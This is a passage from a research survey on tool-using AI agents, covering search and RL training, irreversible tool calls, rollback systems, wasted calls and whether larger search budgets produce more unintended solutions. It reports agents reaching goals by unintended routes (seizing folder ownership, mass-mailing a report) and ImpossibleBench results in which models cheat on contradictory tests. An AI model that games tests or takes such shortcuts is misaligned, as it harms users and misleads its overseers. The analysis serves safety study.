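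TreeFlex's trained research agent also made more retrieval calls, at 30.4 per run compared with 12.8 for FoldAgent and 5.4 for the single-context agent. The extra calls explain only part of its lead over the single-context agent, because a majority vote over five of that agent's runs used nearly as many calls (27.0) but reached only 44.0%. A vote over three FoldAgent runs used 38.5 calls and came within 3.5 points of TreeFlex, a difference that was not statistically significant. On coding tasks, TreeFlex took 29.3 minutes per run and FoldAgent took 6.4.

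### What training on success teaches about order

Li and colleagues trained TreeFlex with a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at the same task and makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. A search scores 1 if the final answer is correct or the repaired code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Penalties apply only to successful searches, which lose 1 point for a malformed or rejected tool call and, on research tasks, 0.2 points for a retrieval call outside the assigned instruction. A second model classifies which calls were out of scope, and repetition alone doesn't put a call out of scope.

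Even with the 0.2 penalty, training can still make an out-of-scope turn more likely. Before scaling, the training signal for a turn is its reward minus the group's average score. If four of eight searches succeed, an ordinary turn in a successful search gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and an out-of-scope turn gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Both turns become more likely, the out-of-scope one by less. The signal for an out-of-scope turn in a successful search is negative only if at least seven of the eight searches succeed.

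"Scope" here means the instruction that Reflection wrote, which may differ from what the user would accept. If the instruction were to get the report, searching the owner's private mail could be in scope. The coding version drops this penalty. Its prompt tells the agent to use credentials only in ways the user has explicitly requested, but the reward includes no check for this.

Without such terms, all successful searches earn the same reward, whatever their length, order or means. Suppose training on the Dana task kept only the runs that reached Dana and taught the model to imitate them exactly. The success rate would rise from 39% to 100%, but 77% of the successes would still be unintended. Methods that repeatedly reinforce sampled successes can make the imbalance worse, because they reinforce the more common kind of success more often.

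The ablations on research tasks fit this picture. Li and colleagues changed how much each part of a search counts in training, without changing the rewards:

| Each gets equal weight | Searches that branched, late in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every search (main version) | 59% | 48.8% |
| Every segment | 66% | 48.4% |
| Every token | 83% | 46.7% |

Searches of quite different shapes thus reached similar accuracy. Giving Reflection's choices more weight had no consistent effect, and neither did penalising instructions that only asked for a final answer. The seven variants were each trained once, and their accuracy ranged from 44.2% to 48.8%. All seven kept the 0.2 penalty, so they don't show what it contributes.

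On coding tasks, the share of searches that returned to an earlier node fell from 43.0% before training to 12.2% after, although no reward term discouraged going back. With equal weight per token, the share fell only to 24.7%.

The weighting can also affect search length. If every search has equal weight, training reinforces each token in a successful 1,000-token search ten times as strongly as each token in a successful 10,000-token search. It also discourages tokens in short failed searches more strongly than tokens in long ones.

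One objection is that agents train under limits on turns and context, which already favour short sequences without any extra term. A sequence that exceeds these limits never earns a reward, and longer sequences have more chances to fail.

The step-wise FoldAgent supports this objection. In training, it received a reward only if it declared that it was finished before it ran out of room. Runs that ended this way rose from 42% to 70%, and the average run shortened from 132 turns to 96, although accuracy fell. An extra penalty for not using branches may have contributed. TreeFlex was trained under a similar rule, but 86% of its runs already ended with an approved solution before training, and its average run grew from 98 turns to 113. A limit seems to shorten runs mainly when many of them reach it.

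Li and colleagues propose, as future work, penalising tokens or tool calls in successful searches. Like a discount on later rewards, this penalty would rank the intended route to Dana above the four-call route but below publish_folder. To rank the intended route first, the reward must also depend on which calls the agent makes, which requires someone or something that can recognise a call the user would not accept.

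## Exploring by acting, and calls that cannot be undone

A reward that depends on which calls an agent makes has to cover either the calls in the returned sequence or all the calls the agent executed while searching. The choice makes no difference for a classical planner, which explores in a model of the world and acts only once it has a plan. But an agent that expands a node by executing the call changes the world even if it later drops the branch.

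### A clean result from a harmful search

Suppose the report that Dana needs is about planned redundancies, and the harness tries calls for real. The search explores three branches:

1. search_files finds only the unreadable folder.
2. send_email asks the whole department whether anyone has a copy of the redundancy report. Nobody replies, and the search drops the branch.
3. request_access succeeds, and send_email delivers the report to Dana.

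The search returns request_access and send_email, both of which the user would accept. But it executed four calls, and one of them emailed the department about the redundancies. If the harness resets the agent's mailbox between branches, that message disappears even from the sent-mail folder.

A search that prefers short sequences can have the same problem. Breadth-first search returned the intended two calls in the original Dana task, but it may expand list_users before request_access. If it does, and it expands nodes by executing calls, it takes over the folder before it reaches the intended solution.

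A safety assessment therefore has to cover every executed call, including those on dropped branches. In the web search by Koh and colleagues, a budget of 20 states with five candidates each allows up to 95 candidate calls. At the 2% risk per call assumed earlier, 95 calls have an 85% chance of including at least one the user would mind, compared with 4% for a two-call result. Most clicks are much safer, but the risk still depends on the size of the search rather than the length of the result.

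### Three classes of call

*POLAR* (2026) notes that classical planning calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. With tools, reversibility also depends on who has seen the change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

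- A *reversible* call meets these conditions. An agent that moves a file within a private folder can move it back.
- A *compensable* call has effects that a further call can make up for at a known, limited cost. An agent that books a hotel room may be able to cancel it for a small fee.
- An *irreversible* call has effects that no later call can restore or make up for. An agent that emails a confidential report to the wrong person cannot make them forget it.

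Papers disagree on how to classify messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation, while Waghmare and Sufi classify any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. The content probably matters more than the tool, since a second email can correct a wrong meeting time but can't take back news of redundancies.

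Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 tool servers. They classed 333 as changing nothing and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. These labels are drafts made with AI help. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help. He agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo than their draft labels indicated.

A tool's class can also depend on circumstances. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

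### Reset and replay

To return to an earlier node, Koh and colleagues reset the website and repeat the calls that led there. The browser's back button is not enough, because it can lose the scroll position and any typed text.

Replay works here because the benchmark's websites are copies that the researchers control. It can't undo effects outside those copies, and may even repeat them. If the email to the department lies on the path to a node with five candidate calls, the harness has to reach that node five times to try them all, and could send the email each time.

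Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some calls cannot be undone, such as placing an order in an online shop. They suggest blocking such calls with a classifier, writing rules by hand for pages that are off limits, or simulating the calls with a model. They also point out that tree search has an advantage here over running several complete attempts and keeping the best, because each of those attempts must finish before the judge can score it.

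### Snapshots

A harness can instead save the whole environment and restore it, as TreeFlex does with files. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) saved and reset a virtual machine to see where each candidate call led. Fewer than 1% of the completed-task states they compared differed from the live run, and the differences were mostly in page colours or advertisements.

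Restoring a snapshot therefore accurately resets what is inside the machine, but it doesn't recall an email the agent has sent. It can also remove the agent's record of sending the email, so the agent may send it again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can always roll back the agent's context by removing the recent text, but can only partly roll back the outside world.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then added an edit by someone else, and then restored the original file. This erased the other person's edit in all eight cases. A merge meant to remove only the agent's change preserved the other person's work in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

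In a database test, dropping a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the two states would have passed.

### Predicting the result before acting

A *world model* predicts what a call will do, so the agent can compare calls without executing them. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, which uses a language model as the world model. WebDreamer proposes several actions, removes irrelevant ones, and briefly describes how each remaining action would change the page. A model then rates each predicted outcome on the three-point scale that Koh and colleagues used. The agent executes the highest-rated action and repeats the process from the real page that results.

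| | One step at a time | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Actions per task, classified-ads site | 3.4 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Seconds per task, same site | 68 | 749 | 184 |
| Success on live sites (Online-Mind2Web) | 26.0% | not run | 37.0% |

Gu and colleagues could not run tree search on the live sites because nobody can reset them. On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer was somewhat less accurate than tree search but executed less than half as many actions.

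The method predicted only one step ahead. The gains shrank with two or three steps because the model generated convenient next actions that weren't available on the predicted page. All the candidates then seemed somewhat correct, which made them hard to tell apart.

Later work has tried to improve the predictions. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a model for Microsoft Office that predicts what an action will change and then draws the next screen, so an agent can preview an edit or deletion. To test how much perfect predictions would help, Nguyen and colleagues gave the judge real future screenshots. On 360 desktop tasks with tutorials, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 57.4% without the screenshots and between 57.5% and 58.0% with them. Future states helped when the agent had no tutorial. The main bottleneck was the judge, which often failed to recognise progress or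 a completed task even when shown the true outcome.

These experiments measured success rather than harm, but a safety check that uses predictions would also depend on its judge. WebDreamer's judge rates only progress on the task. WebDreamer could correctly predict that publish_folder would mail the whole company and still give the call the highest score because Dana gets the report. A screenshot may not show who else received it.

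### WebOperator

Another approach is to put off the calls that are hard to undo. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) built this into a web agent in *WebOperator*. It sorts actions into four types:

- *Safe* actions change only temporary things, such as the scroll position or an open menu. Moving to another page also counts as safe.
- *Destructive* actions change lasting data, for example by submitting a form. Some of these could be undone in principle.
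- *Terminating* actions end the search with an answer.
- *Invalid* actions would cause an error, such as clicking a disabled button.

Before an action runs, WebOperator uses a simple rule to flag most button clicks and some uses of the Enter key as possibly destructive. The rule exempts buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". After the action, WebOperator inspects the network traffic. It treats GET requests, which only fetch data, as harmless, and POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests as destructive. This second check confirmed only about 37% of the flags.

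That figure measures false alarms, not destructive actions that the first rule missed. That rule treats all links as safe, along with all actions by a user who is not logged in. An unsubscribe link that works through a GET request would pass both checks.

WebOperator ranks actions before executing them. A model writes a checklist of milestones for the task and scores each action by how far it would advance them. WebOperator adds the scores of equivalent actions, so two versions of the same click that score 0.4 each rank above a different click that scores 0.5. It generally runs safe actions first, and it runs a destructive action only when no safe one is left. It holds back terminating actions until the search has found enough proposals to stop.

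WebOperator's printed algorithm seems to make exceptions, letting a destructive action compete with other actions on score once the frontier contains more than one destructive action or exceeds its size limit. In the experiments the limit was four, and each expansion generated up to three actions, so the frontier could exceed that limit at the second expansion. Destructive actions may therefore run quite early. When one does, WebOperator discards all the earlier nodes and makes the current page the new root.

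WebOperator goes back to an earlier page by using *checkpoints*, which are pages that have their own address and look the same after a refresh. The agent jumps to the checkpoint nearest the page it wants and repeats only the steps after it, such as filling in a field.

It first tries this in a parallel browser tab. At each step it compares the area around the relevant page element with what it saw on the first visit. If they differ, it closes the tab and chooses another action. If every step matches, it continues in the new tab.

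Dihan and colleagues describe this trial as a backup for when the destructive-action checks fail. The trial protects the agent's current page, but both tabs presumably use the same account. If the checks missed an action that changed data on the server, repeating it in the parallel tab would change the data again.

On WebArena's 812 tasks, WebOperator with GPT-4o succeeded 54.6% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the best earlier tree search and 53.0% for ScribeAgent, which uses no tree search. Its success rate rose from 24.4% with a budget of five steps to 42.7% with ten. WebOperator went back at least once in about 40% of its successful tasks. The comparison with other tree searches is not entirely fair, because WebOperator also retrieves examples from recorded runs on the benchmark's own sites.

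The ablations used a subset of 155 tasks and added features one after another:

| Version | Success | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| + only feasible actions, checked in advance | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| + several varied candidates, duplicates merged | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| + plain tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| + handling of destructive actions, checkpoints | 51.6% | 27.1 |
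| + ranking by type of action | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| + trial in a parallel tab | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse, and most of the later gain came from the ranking. The parallel tab let the agent complete two more of the 155 tasks. Handling destructive actions didn't increase the number completed, but the ablations don't count how many destructive actions each version executed, so this result isn't evidence against the handling.

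Deferral has limits even if the classification is perfect. Some calls can't wait because the search needs their results. For example, the agent has to send request_access before it can find out whether the owner agrees. A deferred call may still run at the end, and deferral alone doesn't check whether the user would accept it.

### Tool calls as transactions

Databases group changes into *transactions*, so that either all of the changes take effect or none do. Several systems from 2026 apply this idea to agents. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) redirects changes to local files into a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks all the calls together, including which data each message came from. It then either commits the changes and sends the approved messages, or discards both. If the search had used a separate outbox for each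 branch, the harness could have deleted the email to the department along with its branch.

The team tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which a harmful effect arises from several calls. An ordinary agent let the effect through in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences, such as output filters and sandbox rules, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The team built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would catch harm elsewhere. In five further scenarios, undoing a bad step took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 checks.

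*CoAgent* (2026) requires a tool's builder to plan for undoing its actions. A tool normally has one part that saves what an undo would need, one that does the work and one that reverses it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and contents. External emails and payments have no reverse part, so the system blocks them until the agents ahead in its ordering have committed their work.

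These systems also need a rule for tools they know nothing about. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs every call and, after a failure, runs a compensating call for each one. If it finds no compensating call, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unknown tool as irreversible. This is the safer default, since a tool may lack a compensating call because nothing can compensate for its effects.

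Caution means more interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, the rules would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per run. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability, especially for external effects.

### Do sandboxes remove the problem?

A careful developer can keep an agent from exploring in the real world by having it search in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that the harness throws away afterwards, and running only the finished solution for real. Koh and colleagues make a similar point about programming and spreadsheets, where a harness can undo or reset everything. Sandboxing largely works for a coding agent in a container without network access, which can delete every file in an abandoned search branch without hurting anyone.

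But resetting a sandbox undoes only the effects that stay inside it. If the sandbox lets the agent send real email, the reset can't undo the message to the department. If it blocks email, the search needs a simulated mail server and a simulated folder owner, and the plan it finds may fail if the simulation is wrong. For example, the simulated owner may grant access when the real one refuses. The agent then has to look for another route outside the sandbox, where every call has real effects.

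## How much longer agents' sequences are than they need to be

Every tool call takes time, usually costs money and may change something, so unnecessary calls matter even when the user would accept all of them. Counting them requires a reference sequence, but nobody knows the shortest sequence for most real tasks. Researchers therefore either build tasks with a known best sequence or use the best one anyone has found, such as a person's recorded run.

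### Measures of excess length

Suppose that request_access, send_email is the reference sequence in the Dana task and that each call costs 1. A run can then be compared with it in several ways:

- The *length ratio* is the number of calls in the run divided by the number in the shortest known sequence.
- The *cost gap* is the run's path cost minus the cost of the cheapest sequence.
- The *edit distance* is the smallest number of calls one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the run into the reference.
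- The *exact-match rate* is the share of runs that are identical to the reference.
- The *redundant-call rate* is the share of calls one could delete without changing the outcome.

None of these three runs is an exact match:

| Run | Length ratio | Cost gap | Edit distance | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request_access, check_address, send_email | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| search_files three times, request_access, send_email | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
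| list_users, change_owner, copy_file, send_email | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 of 4 |

The first run checks Dana's address before sending the report, which is sensible in a company with two Danas, but all the measures count the check as waste. A check helps only in the runs where it finds an error, so a fair measure would have to include those runs and the harm the error would have caused.

The last run takes the unintended route, and it has no redundant calls because that route needs all four. The mass mailing with publish_folder would have a length ratio of 0.5. None of these measures accounts for what the user would accept.

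Edit distance and exact match are also unreliable when a task has several shortest sequences. If an agent has to read files A and B before it writes a summary, the order doesn't matter. But if A comes first in the reference sequence, a run that reads B first has an edit distance of 2 and fails the exact match, even though its length ratio is 1. One could compare each run with the nearest of all the shortest sequences, but there may be too many to list. Ten independent reads have about 3.6 million possible orders.

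Repeated calls are easy to count, but some are useful. An agent may check several times whether a long job has finished, and in ToolPrivBench a second call to the same standard tool always worked.

### Finding the cheapest path in CostBench

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives agents travel-planning tasks for which the cheapest sequence is known. Each task, such as choosing a restaurant, is a fixed chain of steps. The agent identifies the user's preferences, searches for candidates, filters them in one or more rounds and picks one.

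An *atomic* tool does one of these steps and has a random cost between 15 and 25. A *composite* tool does several consecutive steps in one call. Its cost is the sum of the atomic costs plus a random amount that can be positive or negative. If two steps cost 18 and 21 separately, a composite tool that does both may cost a little more or less than 39. The path with the fewest calls may therefore not be the cheapest. The agent can see all the costs.

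No single tool does the whole task. If every shorter series of consecutive steps has its own tool, a five-step task has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible paths and an eight-step task has 2⁷ − 1 = 127. Because the costs are random, two paths are very unlikely to cost exactly the same, so exact match is a reasonable measure here.

The baseline is a greedy rule that always takes the tool with the lowest average cost at the current step. It can go wrong when taking a low-cost tool that covers steps 1 and 2 rules out an even better one that covers steps 2 to 4.

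| | Cheapest path, 5 steps | Cheapest path, 8 steps | Right answer, 5 steps | Right answer, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 92.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% | 94.5% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% | 90.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.5% | 1.6% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3% | 5.3% | 82.9% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | not reported | 63.3% | not reported |
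| Greedy rule | 10.8% | 3.4% | | |

(The paper's text says that the two smaller Qwen models fall to zero at eight steps, but its table has the figures above.)

When tasks grew from five steps to eight, these models gave the right answer about as often but took the cheapest path much less often. On five-step tasks, GPT-5 took the cheapest path more often than it gave the right answer, so at least 3% of its runs followed that path and still gave a wrong answer.

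The excess looks smaller when measured by the cost gap. At five steps, the gap averaged 0.060 for GPT-5, 0.312 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.670 for Qwen3-14B and 2.221 for DeepSeek-V3.1. When Qian and colleagues left out runs with repeated or extra calls, these averages fell to 0.002, 0.015, 0.130 and 0.200. The greedy rule, which makes no such calls, had a gap of 0.269. A small number of runs with redundant calls can therefore account for most of the average excess.

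The definition suggests that the gap is in the same units as the tool costs. If so, the amounts are tiny, because five steps cost about 100 and even the greedy rule overpays by only about 0.3%. One surplus call, costing 20, in every 67 runs would explain the difference between Gemini's two figures. If 0.312 instead meant 31% too expensive, there would have to be about one and a half surplus calls per run, which doesn't fit Gemini's average edit distance of 0.37.

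On this reading, exact match makes the agents look more wasteful than they were. A run that costs a fraction of a percent more than the cheapest path counts as a miss, just like a run that calls the same tool ten times. The models also found the cheapest path more often when the random part of the composite costs was larger, which makes that path stand out more. Costs may differ more in real toolkits than in this benchmark, and missing the cheapest path would then matter more.

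One likely reason for the misses is that models don't consider all the paths. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract the distinct paths each model wrote down while planning. Models that listed a larger share of the possible paths did better, and the share fell as tasks got longer. That fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models search incompletely, though a correlation across a few models can't show that listing more paths would help.

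The benchmark can also change a task midway. The agent gets a message if a tool stops working or the user's preferences change, but not if costs change or composite tools disappear. A cost change lowered GPT-5's exact-match rate by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 matched the cheapest path only 34.9% of the time.

Cost changes harmed performance the most, even though they altered the best path less than tool failures did. The normalised edit distance between the old and new best paths averaged 0.38 for cost changes and 0.54 for tool failures. Cost changes may be more harmful because an error message prompts an agent to replan, whereas an agent that doesn't check the new costs will continue with its outdated plan.

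### Costlier alternatives in the Agent Planning Benchmark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested whether models avoid tools that look useful but waste money. They took 106 tasks that five models had already planned correctly and gave each original tool a cost from 1 to 5. They then added composite tools, which combine two or three steps for less than the steps cost separately. They also added "trap" tools, which are overpriced, split a simple action into needless steps, or return only part of the information so that the agent has to make more calls.

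The models had to write a complete plan with the lowest total cost, without executing it. A language model judged whether each plan was correct.

| Model | Correct plans | Average cost on tasks that all five solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 12.94 |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 13.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5% | 13.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 14.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.5% | 16.15 |

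(The percentages would fit 57 tasks but not 106, so the results may cover only some of the tasks.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 paid 25% more than Gemini 3 Pro on the same tasks. The averages don't show whether it did so because it fell for the traps or because it overlooked the composite tools. They also don't show how much Gemini 3 Pro overpaid, because the benchmark's reference plans are valid but not proven to be the cheapest.

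All five models had solved these tasks before the new tools were added, but failed 9% to 18% of them afterward. Some of these failures may be chance, since a model can fail a task it solved earlier even when nothing has changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the best models show "preliminary economic rationality". The test is easier than CostBench in one respect, because its composite tools are always cheaper than the steps they replace. A model that habitually chose them would do well without adding up any costs.

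### Language models and classical planners

Classical planning problems have exact rules, so a program can check any plan. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared three language models with the planner LAMA on 360 newly generated problems from eight domains. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory.

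They also ran a version in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations. Renaming doesn't affect LAMA or change the shortest plan.

| | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |

GPT-5's tie with LAMA depends on two domains. In Childsnack (making sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts), GPT-5 solved 83 of 90 problems and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, GPT-5 solved 122 of 270 and LAMA solved 171.

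The drop with random names suggests that the models rely partly on what the words mean. Gemini's overall drop was small, but its results changed more within individual domains. With random names, it solved 9 more Spanner problems and 7 more Blocksworld problems, but 13 fewer in Childsnack and 14 fewer in Miconic, which is about running a lift. Each problem was attempted only once, so some of this could be noise. Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems it solved. Relying on names has an advantage for an agent with tools, since a name like publish_folder is a warning about what the tool does.

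These results count solved problems, so failing to find a plan lowers the count, but finding one that is far too long does not. Suppose a tower has ten blocks and the goal is to have the top block on the table and leave the rest as they are. One move is enough, but a model could also take the whole tower apart in nine moves and rebuild the lower part in eight. The checker accepts both plans, although the second is 17 times as long.

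The models produced several valid plans with more than 500 steps. If a model had an independent 99.5% chance of getting each step right, a 500-step plan would be valid only 8% of the time. For a 50% chance of a valid plan, it could make no more than about one error per 720 steps. The models can therefore keep long plans free of errors, but length alone doesn't show whether the problems needed that many steps.

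Corrêa and colleagues plot the lengths of each model's plans, sorted from shortest to longest. A model that solves only easy problems will have short plans, so the plots don't compare plan lengths for the same problem. A fair comparison would use only the problems that both systems solved, as Sun and colleagues did with costs.

Even then, LAMA would be a poor standard for length. Corrêa and colleagues used only its first search, which stops at the first plan it finds, and they note that its plans may be longer than necessary. In the Sokoban tests by Orseau and colleagues, LAMA's plans were on average about 30% longer than those from Levin tree search, and so at least that much longer than necessary. A language model that matched LAMA's lengths could be just as wasteful. Measuring excess length properly requires an optimal planner, which can solve only smaller problems.

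A 2026 revision of the paper adds Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and has a bolder title, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. It still doesn't compare plan lengths problem by problem, so the claim in its title is based on how many problems the models solve.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why a model might find valid plans more easily than short ones. They tested small open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some were about which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others were about which facts can ever become true, or which are *landmarks*, facts that every possible plan has to make true at some point. LAMA uses landmarks to guide its search.

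A statistical model with two separate abilities explained the answers better than one with a single planning ability. In that model, the chance of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns a difference into a probability. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. With factors of 0.95 and 0.3, the chance is about 29%.

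Larger models and those that reasoned longer were better at handling single actions and their effects, but barely better at judging reachability and landmarks. An agent with only the first ability could always find another valid call but would have trouble telling whether it led toward the goal. This may be one source of long sequences, although Huang and colleagues did not measure plan lengths, and even larger models may not have the same weakness.

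The models also had files in which to record the frontier, the visited states and the dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use the files were no more accurate overall with them than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Repeated calls and stuck runs

Some of the extra calls can be seen directly in recorded runs. In *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used rules and a language model to look for repetitive actions in two simulated environments. They define repetitive actions as redundant steps that don't advance the task.

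How often agents repeated themselves depended on whether the environment listed every action available at that moment or gave templates, such as "move [object] to [object]", for the agent to fill in. In ALFWorld, which has about 35 possible actions at a time, agents repeated themselves less with the full list. In SciWorld, which has about 500, most models repeated themselves less with the templates.

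Success rates followed the same pattern. They were 33 percentage points higher on average with the list in ALFWorld, and 8 points higher with the templates in SciWorld. Tool schemas resemble the templates because the agent has to supply the arguments. Some of the unnecessary steps in recorded runs may therefore come from the interface, and presenting the tools differently could reduce them without a better model.

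Some agents also repeat a call after an error. Sun and colleagues gave models 300 partial runs in which an important tool had just failed and a substitute was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10.0%, GPT-5 in 5.7% and Gemini 3 Pro in 0.7%. The benchmark treats switching to the substitute as the best response, but a single retry can be reasonable if the agent cannot tell whether a fault is temporary.

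Agents also make extra calls when they have too many tools. Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that looked relevant but could not help. When GPT-5 planned whole tasks in advance, it included these tools 115 times, and its share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. When it only chose the next steps in a partial run, it used them 23 times, and its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. Agents that plan as they go may therefore be less likely to use unhelpful tools.

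Agents can also stop making progress. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck midway in nearly half of its runs on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks. A smaller model, Gemma with 12 billion parameters, failed to progress in over 30% of its runs even after training on human demonstrations. The agents often looped or pursued a poor intermediate goal. Dividing the task into explicit subgoals during the run raised Gemini's success rate by about 10 percentage points, so some of these runs could have succeeded.

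A length ratio that covers only successful runs leaves out most stuck runs, since those presumably end in failure. Xu and colleagues stopped every run after 30 steps because runs rarely succeeded beyond that point. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each need five calls. It solves six of them in exactly five calls each and loops on the other four until it reaches a limit of 30 calls. Its length ratio on solved tasks is 1.0, but it has made 150 calls for six successes, or 25 calls per success, which is five times as many as each task needed.

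## Whether more search finds more unintended solutions

A developer whose agent keeps failing can give it more runs or more candidates to choose from. This adds calls and may also change the kind of solution the agent returns.

### The argument

A simple argument says that a larger budget makes unintended solutions more common:

1. Some unintended sequences score well.
2. The more sequences a search generates, the more likely it is to generate one of these.
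3. A search that chooses by score then prefers it.

So more search should raise the share of unintended solutions among those that the search returns.

The second premise follows from the formula already used for the risk of several calls. With an independent chance p per attempt, n attempts produce at least one such sequence with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 0.2% chance of finding an unintended solution, the chance that at least one does is 2% for ten attempts, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000. A developer who watches 20 test runs has a 96% chance of seeing no unintended solutions.

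This premise alone is a concern if the harness actually executes every call, even when the search drops the bad branch. The other two premises matter for which solution the search returns.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise depends on the goal test. A developer can try to write a test that unintended sequences fail, or prevent the agent from accessing it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification, so any program that passes has broken the specification. With access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these tasks. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but this also removed useful feedback, and the agents did worse on the original tasks.

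The second premise is that p is the same for every task. Suppose instead that only one task in 100 has a shortcut, and that the agent takes it in 20% of its attempts at that task. The average is still 0.2% per attempt, but 100 attempts at each task would find a shortcut in only 1% of the tasks, compared with 18% if p were the same for all of them.

A more serious objection is that the same formula applies to intended solutions. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding an intended solution, 100 attempts will find at least one 99% of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each problem in two sets of mathematics problems. For many problems, only a small fraction of the samples were correct, so a short search would probably have found no correct answer.

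In ImpossibleBench, allowing agents several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised both the average pass rate on ordinary tasks, from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on contradictory tasks, from 33% to 38%. These figures don't show what share of solutions to ordinary tasks are unintended, because the contradictory tasks have no intended solution that the agent could find instead. The attempts also aren't independent, since the agent learns from each failure.

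The third premise assumes that the unintended solution scores higher than the intended one, and not merely well. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of an unintended success and a 5% chance of an intended one, and the search returns the best-scoring result, or the earliest if there is a tie. The share of returned successes that are unintended is then:

| Attempts | Unintended scores higher | Both score the same | Intended scores higher |
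|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 18% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 3.8% | about 0% |

The argument holds only in the first column. The middle column uses the first-success formula, which does not depend on the number of attempts and applies to tests that a solution either passes or fails. The first column is more likely to apply when the score is a matter of degree, such as a program's speed or the share of tests it passes, and honest work rarely gets a top score.

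The share of successes that are unintended can still rise without any preference for unintended solutions if tasks differ in difficulty. In the earlier example, half the tasks are easy, half are hard, and the shortcut is equally likely on both. Unintended solutions make up 2% of the successes with one attempt per task, about 15% with up to 100 attempts, and 34% with no limit. The share rises because the extra attempts mostly go to hard tasks, where shortcuts make up more of the successes.

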